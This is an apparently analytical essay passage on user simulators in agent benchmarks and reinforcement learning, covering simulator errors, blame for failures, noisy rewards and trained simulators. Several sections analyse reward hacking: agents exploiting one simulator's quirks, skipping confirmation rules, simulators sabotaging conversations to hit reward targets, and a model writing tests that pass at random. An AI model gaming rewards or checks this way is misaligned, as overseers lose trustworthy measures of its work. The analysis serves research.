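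The 40% success rate for plain Gemini is probably a misprint. It is identical to the Llama figure, including the margins of error, and it would mean that nearly half of all conversations failed through no fault of the agent or the customer. The study also reports how often Gemini and the matching person had the same result, and those figures fit a success rate of about 70% much better. If that is right, plain Gemini is 9 points from the human success rate and CUE is 12, so CUE loses its reported advantage on this measure.

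By these figures, a plain GPT-5.4 Mini spoils about as many conversations as a screened human participant, Gemini spoils fewer, and the small, older Llama model spoils far more.

The same figures help explain why the agent did 9 points better with plain GPT-5.4 Mini than with people. The agent's mistakes caused about 20% of the human conversations to fail and 16% of the simulated ones. Environment faults and failures without a clear label together account for roughly another 11% of the human conversations and 5% of the simulated ones. User errors contributed nothing to the gap. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that simulators are an "easy mode" for agents, although some of the gap may come from people reaching the length limit more often.

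Both the user share and adjusted success can mislead. If GPT-5.2 had made half as many mistakes with people, the user share would have risen from 21% to about 28%, even though the people behaved the same. With RealUserSim, GPT-5.4 Mini's adjusted success is 74%, almost exactly the human figure, even though it ruined a third of its conversations. Adjusted success excludes those failures.

### Losing the earbuds condition

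The three kinds of user failure are stopping too early, abandoning the assigned identity or task, and other failures, including inventing constraints and making statements that contradict the task. Most goal drift would fall into the last group, but Kantharuban and Mueller don't report how many failures there were of each kind.

In one human case, the participant played a customer who wants to exchange a pair of wireless earbuds for the cheapest pair "from the rest of that order" with the same water resistance as the others. The right choice costs $232.49. The shop also sells a suitable pair for $226.49, but it isn't in the order. The participant asked the agent to pick the cheapest option and accepted when it proposed the $226.49 pair, so the exchange failed the check.

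A GPT-5.4 Mini simulator with CUE instructions based on this person's conversation made the same wrong exchange. It first asked for the cheapest other pair in the order. The agent listed both pairs and explained which one was in the order, but the simulator still chose the wrong one. The plain simulator chose correctly. The CUE simulator also chose correctly in two further runs, so its match with the person's error may have been partly luck.

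Fault is hard to assign in such cases. Kantharuban and Mueller give another conversation about these earbuds as an example of agent error. The customer picks the $226.49 pair from the agent's list, and they blame the agent for offering it. When a customer loses track of a condition, the mistake can therefore be counted as the agent's, which is another reason to think that the 21% understates human error.

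The two studies also interpret one airline conversation differently. The customer gives a reservation number, then objects that it is the wrong reservation when the agent opens it. Kantharuban and Mueller classify this as a simulator error and note that the customer also asked for four bags instead of three and forgot to change a passenger. But the quoted messages match those of a human participant in the earlier study. There, Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as a person's natural reaction to an agent that retrieved the wrong reservation, although the agent had opened the one the customer named.

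### A much higher estimate of human error

*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri and colleagues, covers fewer tasks but a wider range of people. It used 18 retail tasks and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers told participants not to invent information and otherwise to behave naturally. For both people and simulators, they removed names and personality descriptions from the tasks.

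To set the difficulty levels, they ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times per task. They then took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close, but the ECE was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

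The gap on the hardest tasks is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same five runs to select the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. A second set of simulator runs would therefore also have scored above 0%. This selection effect doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, but that result comes from only three tasks.

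Agents in the study also did better with some groups of people than others. Their success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. A simulator tuned to match an average person could still represent many customers poorly.

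The sharpest disagreement with the CUE study concerns blame. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty:

| Cause of failure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| The customer alone | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The agent alone | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer and agent together | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

People caused 62.2% of the failures here, but only 21% in the CUE study. At the US failure rate, this means user error caused very roughly a third of all conversations to fail, compared with 8% in the CUE study. Filtering out careless participants would explain some of the difference. GPT-5.2 may also catch more of a customer's mistakes than GPT-4o before they cause a failure. The labelling also differed, since the researchers did it themselves in one study and a language model did most of it in the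 other. The available data can't separate these explanations, so there isn't yet a reliable figure for normal human error on these tasks.

### Should a simulator make human mistakes?

One view is that a simulator should follow its instructions exactly, because the end-state check depends on the customer still wanting what the script specifies. Shi and colleagues apply this standard in *τ-Knowledge*, where a contradictory constraint or a departure from the goal can count as a critical error even if a person might have done the same. The User Fidelity Score in UserProxyBench also measures how closely a simulator follows its script, though Jain and Sandhu regard realism as a complementary goal and warn that a high-scoring simulator may not represent real users.

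The other view is that a simulator should err as people do, because deployed agents will meet customers who misspeak and forget, and a test with flawless customers can't measure how well agents cope with that. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators as practice partners for agents, scores them on how closely they match people, both in their behaviour and in the success rates agents achieve with them. Kantharuban and Mueller also compare who causes the failures. Human users caused 21% of them, Gemini with CUE 16% and plain Gemini 9%, so by this measure Gemini with CUE is the better simulator, though someone who wants an obedient one would prefer plain Gemini.

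Imitating people's style doesn't reliably reproduce their mistakes. One method in the CUE study, PPol, gave Gemini a persona that a classifier scored 0.89 out of 1 for human-likeness, though the score is biased in PPol's favour because its developers optimised it on the same features. Yet the agent passed only 27% of conversations with this simulator, and the simulator caused 88% of the failures. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29.

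Participants' mistakes also don't necessarily show how real customers behave. A participant who asks for the cheapest earbuds but forgets to add "from the rest of that order" has failed to follow a stranger's instructions, while a real shopper who makes the same request may simply want the cheapest earbuds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a genuine need. The studies show how often people make mistakes with a script, but real customers may forget their own wishes much less often, or change them more freely.

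The case for exact instructions is therefore stronger as long as the benchmark keeps its fixed answer key. Exact instructions still allow simulated customers to be unpleasant or unclear, since a simulator can be deliberately difficult without changing its goal. A benchmark should include human-like changes of mind only if its scoring can handle them.

### Scoring a conversation after the customer contradicts the goal

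Someone who wants the customer to follow instructions exactly would normally discard or rerun a conversation in which the customer contradicts the goal. This avoids blaming the agent for the customer's mistakes, but the rule has to cover passes as well as failures. Suppose the customer contradicts the goal in 20 of 100 conversations, and half of these pass by luck. If the agent passes 60 of the other 80, its score on sound conversations is 75%. Removing only the spoiled failures raises the score to 70 out of 90, or 78%. Adjusted success has the same bias because it removes failures blamed on the user but keeps every pass. Discarding conversations also leaves a larger share of easy tasks in the test if customers contradict the goal more often on hard ones.

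If simulated customers should behave like people, it makes sense to repair the check so that it accepts whatever the customer knowingly settled on. Exchanging the earbuds for the $226.49 pair could then count as a success. This would probably change many scores, because participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed. Some of those failures probably came from faulty answer keys, and some participants may have been satisfied because they had forgotten a condition.

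A repaired check is weak with today's agreeable simulators. If the customer accepts anything, the check will count almost any outcome as correct, and an agent can pass by talking the customer out of the original request. The check would have to distinguish customers who change their minds freely from those who do so because the agent gave them wrong information.

The remaining option is to count the failure against the agent, as τ-bench does now. This can be defended as a measure of how often customers get what they originally came for, and it gives agents credit for catching mistakes. In the CUE earbuds conversation, the customer had asked for a pair from the order, so the agent could have pointed out the conflict before making the exchange. But the forgetful Ivan never mentions a gift card, so no agent could remind him of it. When an agent can see a contradiction, it can only ask the customer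 to confirm. In the conversation where Ivan takes back his refusal to cancel, failing the agent penalises it for respecting his answer.

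## AReaL-SEA and EAU: simulator errors as false training signals

A later audit can correct a benchmark score that wrongly fails an agent, but in reinforcement learning the score also changes the agent. The agent talks with simulated users thousands of times, a program scores each conversation, and the training algorithm makes behaviour from high-scoring conversations more likely and behaviour from low-scoring ones less likely. If a simulated user makes the task impossible and the agent scores zero, the algorithm still makes whatever the agent did less likely.

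### One ruined conversation in eight

Many teams train tool-using agents with GRPO, the method that Mehri and colleagues used to train their simulators. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

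$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an agent handles Ivan Hernandez's air purifier correctly in eight conversations. In seven of them, Ivan learns that the refund can't go to a gift card and keeps his order, so the reward is 1. In the eighth, the simulator forgets the gift card and asks for a cancellation. The agent lists the order details, gets an explicit yes and cancels, and the reward is 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the advantages are:

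$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx +0.38 \qquad A_{\text{ruined}} = \frac{0 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65$$

Every message and tool call the agent wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage. All eight conversations start in much the same way, and the effects on these shared steps roughly cancel, since seven times 0.38 is about 2.65. The remaining penalty falls on the steps that occur only in the eighth conversation, where the agent asks Ivan to confirm the cancellation and then cancels at his request. Training makes these steps less likely, although the shop's policy requires them.

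The algorithm would penalise a real mistake by the agent equally. If the agent had cancelled without permission in one of the other seven conversations, that conversation and the ruined one would both get an advantage of −1.73. Simulator errors can also favour the agent. If the agent wrongly promised a gift card refund in all eight conversations, and Ivan happened to lose interest in cancelling in one of them, that one would pass with an advantage of +2.65.

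Scoring each turn separately doesn't solve this. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) penalises any turn that undoes progress towards the expected database. This helps locate a real mistake in a long conversation. But if a simulated customer drifts halfway through the task and asks for the wrong change, the method penalises the agent for making the change the customer requested.

### Which errors stay in the training data

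When the simulator ruins every attempt at a task, it does little direct harm. All eight rewards are 0, so each equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Many training systems drop such groups, along with groups in which every attempt passes. An intermittent error is worse because it makes the rewards within a group differ, so these systems keep the group and train on it.

The filter can concentrate these errors. If a flawless agent trained with a simulator that randomly ruined 12% of conversations (the critical error rate for retail in the 2025 audit of τ²-bench), about 36% of groups of eight would contain no ruined conversation. The filter would drop those groups because every attempt passed. In the 64% that remained, about 19% of conversations would be ruined, and every difference in reward that the agent learned from would come from the simulator. With a weaker agent, most differences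 would come from its own mistakes, so false signals matter more as the agent improves.

Random errors are still less damaging than this suggests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of wrong rewards, mostly in maths and programming, and summarise the effect of random errors with one number:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here ρ⁺ is the share of bad attempts that wrongly pass and ρ⁻ is the share of good attempts that wrongly fail. Before the division by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the average difference in reward between good and bad attempts by J. If 12% of good attempts fail and no bad ones pass, J is 0.88. The agent learns more slowly but still learns the right thing on average.

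This tolerance has limits. In one experiment by Plesner, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points compared with an error-free run, while flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates of up to 15% kept it within 2 points. Individual flips resemble a simulator that ruins a task now and then, and group flips resemble one that ruins it every time.

Errors that depend on what the agent does are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, an agent can avoid some of the premature terminations in the τ²-bench audit by changing an order without asking for confirmation. Within a group, attempts that broke the confirmation rule would pass more often, so training would steadily favour them.

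### Fine-tuning the user before the agent

AReaL-SEA is a system for generating customer-service tasks, example conversations and programs that check the outcome. In *From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used its output to train agents and tested them on τ²-bench. They found that open-weight models were unreliable at playing the customer when the customer had its own tools, as in telecom.

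Two conversations in which the customer has identical instructions illustrate the problem. In the first, an off-the-shelf model plays the customer. It ignores the agent's instructions and uses one irrelevant tool after another, and the task fails. In the second, a fine-tuned version of the model plays the customer. It follows the agent's instruction and uses the right tool, and the task succeeds. The training algorithm receives the first outcome with no indication that the customer was at fault.

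The remedy was to fine-tune the user model on AReaL-SEA's synthetic conversations before using it to train the agent. This differs from the training by Mehri and colleagues, who also rewarded simulators directly for keeping each part of their goal. Gao and colleagues then compared the two user models in telecom, starting from the same agent each time. The agent and the user both came from the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, and the agent had already learned from example conversations:

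| Stage of agent training | Telecom pass^1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 28.5% |
| After learning from example conversations | 85.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the off-the-shelf user | 75.6% |
| Or reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned user | 95.6% |

GPT-4.1 played the customer in the final tests, so the off-the-shelf simulated user can't have disrupted those conversations. Reinforcement learning with that simulated user had made the agent worse than it was before.

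The 20-point gap between the last two rows is the effect of fine-tuning the user. It is much smaller than the agent's overall gain of 67 points, of which 57 came from the example conversations. The larger Qwen3-235B rose from 58.0% to 73.0% in airline, from 59.9% to 75.0% in retail and from 53.7% to 98.3% in telecom. These gains also reflect the whole method, because Gao and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of user models for this model.

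It's less clear why the agent got worse instead of merely learning more slowly. The simulator's errors may have depended on the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have adapted to a customer who ignores instructions and then done badly with GPT-4.1, which mostly follows them. Heavy random noise could also be the cause, since Gupta and Joshi describe one model, Llama-3.1-8B, that collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were flipped. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so the exact size of the gap is also uncertain.

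The comparison also provides little evidence about lost conditions. In the paired example, the customer uses its phone badly, which can't happen in retail or airline tasks because those customers have no phone. A user model that forgets a gift card condition might do as much damage, but no one has run the equivalent experiment in those domains with *AReaL-SEA*.

Two other choices in the training recipe were meant to reduce noise. In the airline domain, increasing the number of conversations per training step from 256 to 512 raised pass^1 from 64–66% to about 70%. Dropping groups with identical rewards raised it from 65.0% to 70.5%. This filter seems to help overall, even though it can concentrate simulator errors. However, its gain is only 11 more passes on 50 tasks with four runs each.

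### Leaving ruined conversations out

Another approach is to keep the imperfect simulated user and remove its worst conversations. In *AutoForge* (2025), a language model reads each training conversation together with the user's intent and judges whether the user gave false information, went beyond the intent or failed to answer a question properly. The system can then mask the conversation so that it has no effect on training.

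In the example with eight Ivans, masking would remove the ruined conversation and leave seven passes, each with an advantage of 0, so the agent would learn nothing false. But the judge has to recognise the error, and even the best filter that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested discarded most sound conversations when they set it to catch nearly all the altered ones. *AutoForge*'s judge may also discard conversations with harmless errors, since its instructions tell it to count any out-of-scope detail as a mistake.

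Masking also has to cover passes caused by simulator errors. *AutoForge* describes its judge as looking for user mistakes that lead to failure. If a system masks only failures, an agent that passes because the simulated customer mistakenly gave up a demand still gets a positive advantage.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) measures how much of the variation in reward comes from bad luck, without judging individual conversations. It studies agents whose tools fail at random. The same agent attempts a task eight times under each of eight fixed schedules of faults, giving 64 rewards. If the rewards differ mainly between schedules, the faults are responsible, and if they differ mainly within a schedule, the agent's own choices are. The method is harder to apply to a simulated customer, because a change in the agent's wording can change everything the customer says afterwards.

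### Editing the user during training

In *EAU* (short for environment, agent and user), Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a supervising model repair the training set-up during training. The supervisor, Claude Opus 5 in most experiments, reads conversations and training statistics, looks for the cause of problems, and can change the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings without a restart.

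It can also replace some of the language model's replies with rule-based ones. The rule-based user is a program that reads the agent's message and picks a reply by fixed rules, such as how many facts to reveal at once. It can't drift from its goal the way a language model does, but its rules may be wrong or too rigid for what the agent says.

The researchers compared the three kinds of user on ColBench, a benchmark in which the agent writes a Python function with a simulated collaborator who can see a hidden reference solution. The agent was the small model Qwen3-4B. The table adds two versions with a supervising model:

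| Training set-up | Pass score | Stricter success score |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model user only | 0.284 ± 0.046 | 0.200 ± 0.044 |
| Rule-based user only | 0.229 ± 0.004 | 0.177 ± 0.012 |
| Half and half | 0.294 ± 0.019 | 0.213 ± 0.032 |
| Supervising model with only a general instruction | 0.317 ± 0.038 | 0.207 ± 0.035 |
| Full EAU | 0.685 ± 0.009 | 0.600 ± 0.015 |

The mixed user beat the language model by 0.010, which is less than the standard deviation of either score, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing in rules helps. Rules alone did worse, but that gap of 0.055 is only slightly larger than the language model's standard deviation of 0.046. The standard deviations come from three evaluations of each trained agent, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

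Full EAU scored 0.685, a far bigger improvement, but mixing users can't explain much of it because the half-and-half version scored only 0.294. Cai and colleagues didn't test each of the supervisor's other changes separately. In the two runs they analysed in detail, the mixture stayed at 50% throughout, so there is no evidence yet that adjusting it during training is useful.

Their records of what went wrong are more informative. The most serious fault was in the code that counted the agent's questions. It skipped any turn in which the agent both asked and answered something, which deadlocked 41% of conversations. A simulated user that kept to its goal better would not have prevented this.

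Two other changes made the user reveal too much. When the supervisor let the rule-based user give three facts per reply instead of one, the user disclosed the reference solution in replies of 837 characters. When the supervisor made the user volunteer information more often, success rose, but the share of turns with questions fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes.

The second of these is relevant to a concern raised by Jain and Sandhu, who found that an unchanged agent asks fewer questions when the customer volunteers answers. They warned that training could reinforce this, but they didn't train any agents. The fall from 40% to 26% happened during training, so it may be the effect they feared. The agent may also just have skipped questions that the customer had already answered. Telling these apart would require testing the trained agent with a customer who volunteers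 less.

EAU uses PPO instead of group comparisons. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in the conversation, then compares the actual reward with the prediction. When a simulator error ruins a conversation, the reward still falls below the prediction, so the agent still receives a false signal. On τ²-bench, full EAU raised the average score from 18.5% with plain PPO to 21.5%, a modest gain that left the agent still failing most tasks.

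### Learning the simulator instead of the job

Simulated users can distort training even when they follow their instructions. If a simulator always reacts the same way, the agent can learn phrasings that work only on that simulator. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking.

They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer, whose wording varied little at temperature 0.1 and much more at 1.0. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and learned faster, which would normally be a good sign.

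The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. In retail, the agent trained with the predictable customer reached its highest score after about 600 to 700 steps. Its score then fell sharply, even though its training reward stayed high. The other agent held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, neither agent declined. The fall therefore shows a loss of ability with unfamiliar customers, which the training simulator couldn't reveal.

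Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent found ways to draw out extra hints or favourable replies, but they don't show transcripts of this. The drop could instead come from habits that suit DeepSeek's style but confuse GPT-4.1.

Their result also affects how to read LOGIGEN's main score of 79.5% on τ²-bench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and that test. The training used the higher temperature, which held up better with GPT-4.1, but in their own experiment, testing with the same customer model used in training missed the problem.

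Later work supports the general finding. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that agents trained against a single simulator adapt to its most common behaviour and do worse with other simulators and real people. Making the simulator choose from a wider range of replies raised the agents' success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% on benchmarks that included τ²-bench.

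The choice of simulated customer for training also mattered in *MIMESIS*, where agents trained with its purpose-built simulator did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with any of nine other models as the customer. The purpose-built simulator was trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing its requirements gradually, so the benefit may come from harder or more realistic customers as much as from more varied ones.

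However, training with more difficult customers doesn't always produce better agents. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with customers whose replies lost some of their content before reaching the agent. This prepared the agents for such customers no better than training with complete replies did. An agent can't learn to satisfy a condition it never receives, and the missing content included information that the reward depended on.

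This makes a low temperature a poor way to stop drift during training. It may give more consistent rewards, but it also makes the customer easier to exploit. Ivan's simulator could ask about the gift card in many ways, as long as it refuses the credit card every time. LOGIGEN's experiment doesn't separate variation in wording from variation in the goal, because raising the temperature increases both.

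## SEAD: why a simulator rewarded for difficulty stops playing its part

Zeng and colleagues found that an agent trained with one predictable customer did worse with another. One way to prevent this is to train the customer too, so that it keeps finding the agent's weak points. The customer then needs its own reward, and the simplest choice is to reward it when the agent fails. In *SEAD*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated customer against an agent and measured a lower success rate than the agent had before any training. Simple arithmetic shows why this kind of training tends to go wrong.

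### Why drifting pays

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability s when the customer follows the script and s′ when the customer drifts. A simulator that earns 1 when the agent fails and 0 when it passes will average 1 − s by staying faithful and 1 − s′ by drifting. The gain from drifting is:

$$(1 - s') - (1 - s) = s - s'$$

If the drift makes the task impossible, s′ is 0 and the simulator's reward rises to 1.0. Without drifting, the reward would be 0.8 with a weak agent that passes 20% of the time and 0.1 with an agent that passes 90% of the time, so the incentive to drift grows as the agent improves.

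The simulator doesn't have to plan any of this. Ivan Hernandez's simulator forgot the gift card in one of eight conversations, and that conversation gave the agent an advantage of −2.65. A simulator trained on the opposite reward gets +2.65 for that conversation and −0.38 for each of the seven in which it followed the script. Training therefore makes the accidental lapse more likely.

A simulator could also earn reward honestly, for instance by making Ivan so vague that the agent makes real mistakes. If that lowers the agent's success from 90% to 60%, the simulator gains 0.3, a third of what it would gain by asking for the wrong cancellation. The wrong cancellation is also much easier to stumble on, because it takes only one sentence. (Even in UserProxyBench, where no one trained the customers to cause failures, the agent's pass rate was 0.515 lower when they deviated from the goal.)

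The same problem exists in systems where one model writes maths or coding tasks and another solves them. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − s as a common reward for the model that writes the tasks. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a similar reward but adds terms that discourage repetitive and malformed tasks, because a model rewarded only for difficulty may produce them.

In the version that *CompassPlay* describes, the reward applies only to problems that some attempts solve and others don't. This rules out constant sabotage but not frequent sabotage. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts, and the simulator earns nothing if they all fail. If the agent passes each attempt with probability p, the simulator's expected reward is:

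$$(1 - p) - (1 - p)^8$$

The simulator's average reward is highest when the agent's pass rate, p, is about 0.26. Against an agent that would pass 90% of faithful conversations, the simulator reaches that rate by ruining 71% of them at random, which raises its average reward from 0.10 to 0.65.

### How large a penalty has to be

A judge could read each conversation and subtract a penalty λ from the simulator's reward when it finds drift. Let c be the share of drifting conversations that the judge flags and f the share of faithful ones that it flags by mistake. Staying faithful pays better if:

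$$\lambda > \frac{s - s'}{c - f}$$

With s = 0.9, s′ = 0 and a perfect judge, any penalty above 0.9 is enough. If the judge catches half of the drift and raises no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 1.8. If it catches a tenth, the penalty must exceed 9.

This formula needs the judge's catch rate for each kind of drift rather than its average, because training pushes the simulator towards whatever the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 90% of customers who hang up early but only 5% of those who treat a firm condition as a mild preference. A penalty of 2 would stop the early hang-ups, but stopping the second kind of drift would take a penalty above 18. If the judge also flags 5% of faithful customers, no penalty is large enough to stop that second kind. Such blind spots are realistic, since the judge in UserProxyBench found no fault in 23 of 54 conversations where the customer had skipped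 a required change to the phone.

A very large penalty also discourages legitimate difficulty. If λ is 5 and vagueness lowers the agent's success by 0.3, the penalty cancels the whole gain once vague customers trigger false alarms 6 percentage points more often than clear ones. The simulator may then do best by playing an easy customer, even though it is being trained to challenge the agent.

Gul and colleagues had a related problem when they trained simulators to sound natural. Several of the naturalness rewards they tried produced less natural messages than training without one. They interpret this as the simulator exploiting a flawed measure. Like their detector, a judge of drift would probably need regular retraining, with examples of the drift it had missed.

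### Aiming for half

Many systems aim for a success rate near 50% instead of rewarding failure, because a task that the agent always passes or always fails gives GRPO nothing to compare. *SPICE* (2025) tested four rewards for a model that sets reasoning problems. The solver's overall score was highest, at 44.9, with a reward based on the variance of the solver's results. It was 43.6 with a reward from an earlier system, R-Zero, that peaks when half of the solver's answers agree, 41.4 with a reward for any problem that was neither trivial nor impossible, and 40.7 with 1 − s.

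But a success rate doesn't show why the agent failed. If the target is t, a simulator can hit it by following the script in most conversations and ruining a share x of them at random:

$$x = 1 - \frac{t}{s}$$

With s = 0.9 and a target of 50%, x is about 44%. Out of 100 conversations, 50 fail, but the agent causes fewer than 6 of those failures. It can learn nothing useful from the other 44 because nothing it did caused them. With a perfect agent, the simulator would ruin half of the conversations and cause every failure.

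The ruined conversations also weaken the signal from the rest. With a faithful customer, a good attempt earns 1 and a bad one 0, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. With the saboteur, a good attempt earns 0.56 on average, and the standard deviation rises to 0.5. The average difference in advantage between good and bad attempts therefore falls from about 3.3 to 1.1. Rewarding the simulator for variance doesn't help, because the variance of pass-or-fail results is s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, and this also peaks at 50%.

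*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes the same argument about a system in which one model plants bugs in software and another fixes them. If the first model can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random with whatever probability maximizes its reward. Requiring consistent test results doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute a seemingly random result from the text of the second model's code. If the tests are fixed, the first model can hide a random fault in the program itself. The argument is theoretical, and according to the paper, a model might not find such a strategy if it doesn't understand its own situation. A simulated customer has a much simpler strategy available, which is to hang up in about half of its conversations.

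Some evidence suggests that training can spoil the tasks. R-Zero derives its answers from the models' own outputs rather than a fixed answer key. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63% during training. This doesn't prove that the reward caused the drop, because harder problems would lower the accuracy even if the problem-setter were working as intended.

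### Restaurant owners on the telephone

Dai and colleagues work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. Their agents phone restaurant owners and try to persuade them to join a promotion. A call succeeds if the owner agrees and fails if the owner refuses or the call reaches 15 turns. The same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, plays both the agent and the owner.

Each owner starts with one of five levels of cooperation, four of emotion and six of trust, which makes 120 combinations. The owners also have habits drawn from more than 100,000 real conversations, such as asking whether the caller is an AI or worrying about the cost. Their mood improves or worsens during the call depending on what the agent does.

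The simulated owner therefore decides whether the agent succeeds. Dai and colleagues argue that if they trained the owner too, it would force the success rate to about 50% by accepting or rejecting offers regardless of how the agent behaved. So they train only the agent and leave the role-play model alone. The one thing that adapts on the owner's side is the choice of starting profile. A separate component records the agent's completion rate (CR) for each combination of cooperation, emotion and trust, and picks profiles with a probability proportional to:

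$$1 - |CR - 0.5|$$

A profile with which the agent succeeds half the time gets a weight of 1, and one with which it always or never succeeds gets 0.5. This preference is mild, since a profile with which the agent never succeeds still comes up half as often as one with which it succeeds half the time. This component has no influence once the call begins, so it can't bring the success rate to 50% by making the owner hang up.

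| Version | Completion rate | Agent's accuracy in reading the owner's mood |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 38.7% | 0.883 |
| Agent and owner both trained | 35.2% | 0.156 |
| Agent trained, owner fixed | 47.7% | 0.450 |
| With profile sampling | 50.2% | 0.877 |
| Full SEAD | 52.0% | 0.912 |

Full SEAD also beat GPT-4o, which completed 44.2% of calls. But ordinary training with a fixed owner accounted for 9.0 points of SEAD's 13.3-point gain over the base model. Profile sampling and the analysis of past mistakes that steers it added the other 4.3. Dai and colleagues calculate running costs for 1,000 conversations. If each test also used 1,000, the final gain of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

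Adaptive sampling may have done more to help the agent judge the owner's mood. Training with a fixed owner and no profile sampling cut the agent's accuracy on this by about half, and sampling restored it. But the reported standard deviation for the 0.450 is exactly zero, which is odd for a measurement over many conversations and might mean that the agent gave the same kind of default answer every time.

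### Did they measure the collapse?

Dai and colleagues argue that a trained owner would ignore the agent before they present any results. Their ratings of the role-play model cover only the untrained version. GPT-5.1 gave it 4.67 out of 5 for humanness, with high scores whether the agent was a skilled human, SEAD's own agent or a poor one. They take this to mean that the owner responds to the agent's conduct, but an owner could sound human and still decide at random. The main results are better evidence. Completion rates ranged from 31.6% with DeepSeek-Chat to 52.0% with SEAD, so the agent does affect the untrained owner's decision.

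In an ablation study, which removes parts of the system to see what they contribute, Dai and colleagues measured the harm of training the owner. The completion rate was 35.2% with a trained owner and 47.7% with a fixed one. The trained owner also scored 3.3 for humanness, while the owner in full SEAD scored 4.7.

SEAD's proposed cause is that the trained owner began accepting and hanging up arbitrarily, but the paper doesn't count either behavior or show that the owner accepted good and bad agents equally often. The drop in the agent's accuracy to 0.156 fits this explanation, because an agent can't infer an owner's mood from replies that have little to do with it.

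SEAD doesn't give the exact reward for the trained owner. A reward for failure alone would give the owner no reason to accept, so the arbitrary acceptances suggest that the reward favored a success rate of about 50%. In this version the owner also chose its own starting state, so training wasn't necessarily the only change.

The biggest uncertainty is who played the owner in the test calls. If the trained owner did, the 35.2% partly reflects an owner who hangs up at random, and the agent itself may be no worse than before. Testing both agents with the same untrained owner would settle this. If the untrained owner played every test call, the 35.2% is much stronger evidence that the agent got worse, but the 52.0% then comes from the same simulator that SEAD trained with, and testing on that simulator can miss a loss of ability with other customers.

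### From consent to a fixed end state

τ-bench takes away part of the owner's power. A customer can't make the agent pass just by agreeing, because the end-state check decides. If a weak agent keeps failing, a simulator aiming for 50% could help by giving information early, but it has no equivalent of the restaurant owner's arbitrary yes.

The simulator can still make the agent fail. In most tasks, it only has to hang up before the agent makes the required change. Hanging up wouldn't work in Ivan's task, because his order should stay as it is, but his simulator can ask for the cancellation instead. In both cases s′ is close to 0, so the gain from drifting is about as large as in SEAD.

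Drift is easier to recognise in τ-bench than in SEAD. No one can say whether a particular restaurant owner ought to have joined the promotion, so arbitrary refusals show up only as a pattern over many calls. Refusals can distort results even when no one has trained the simulator to refuse, as happened in *MIMESIS* when Claude Opus 5 played the user in a persuasion task. In τ-bench, Ivan is scripted not to cancel without a gift-card refund, so a judge with the script can check whether he kept to that. A penalty for drift therefore has a better chance of working in τ-bench, provided the judge sees the script.

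Other training systems could also adopt SEAD's remedy by leaving the customer model fixed and using past pass rates to choose the next task, or the customer's mood and manner. But the sampling rule doesn't distinguish difficult tasks from broken ones. Suppose an agent passes 95% of conversations on two tasks when the customer behaves correctly, but the simulator ruins 45% of the conversations on one of them. The measured pass rates are 95% on the sound task and 52% on the broken one, which get weights of 0.55 and 0.98, so the rule would pick the broken task almost twice as often. Someone would have to remove such tasks first, or calculate pass rates only from conversations in which the customer behaved correctly.

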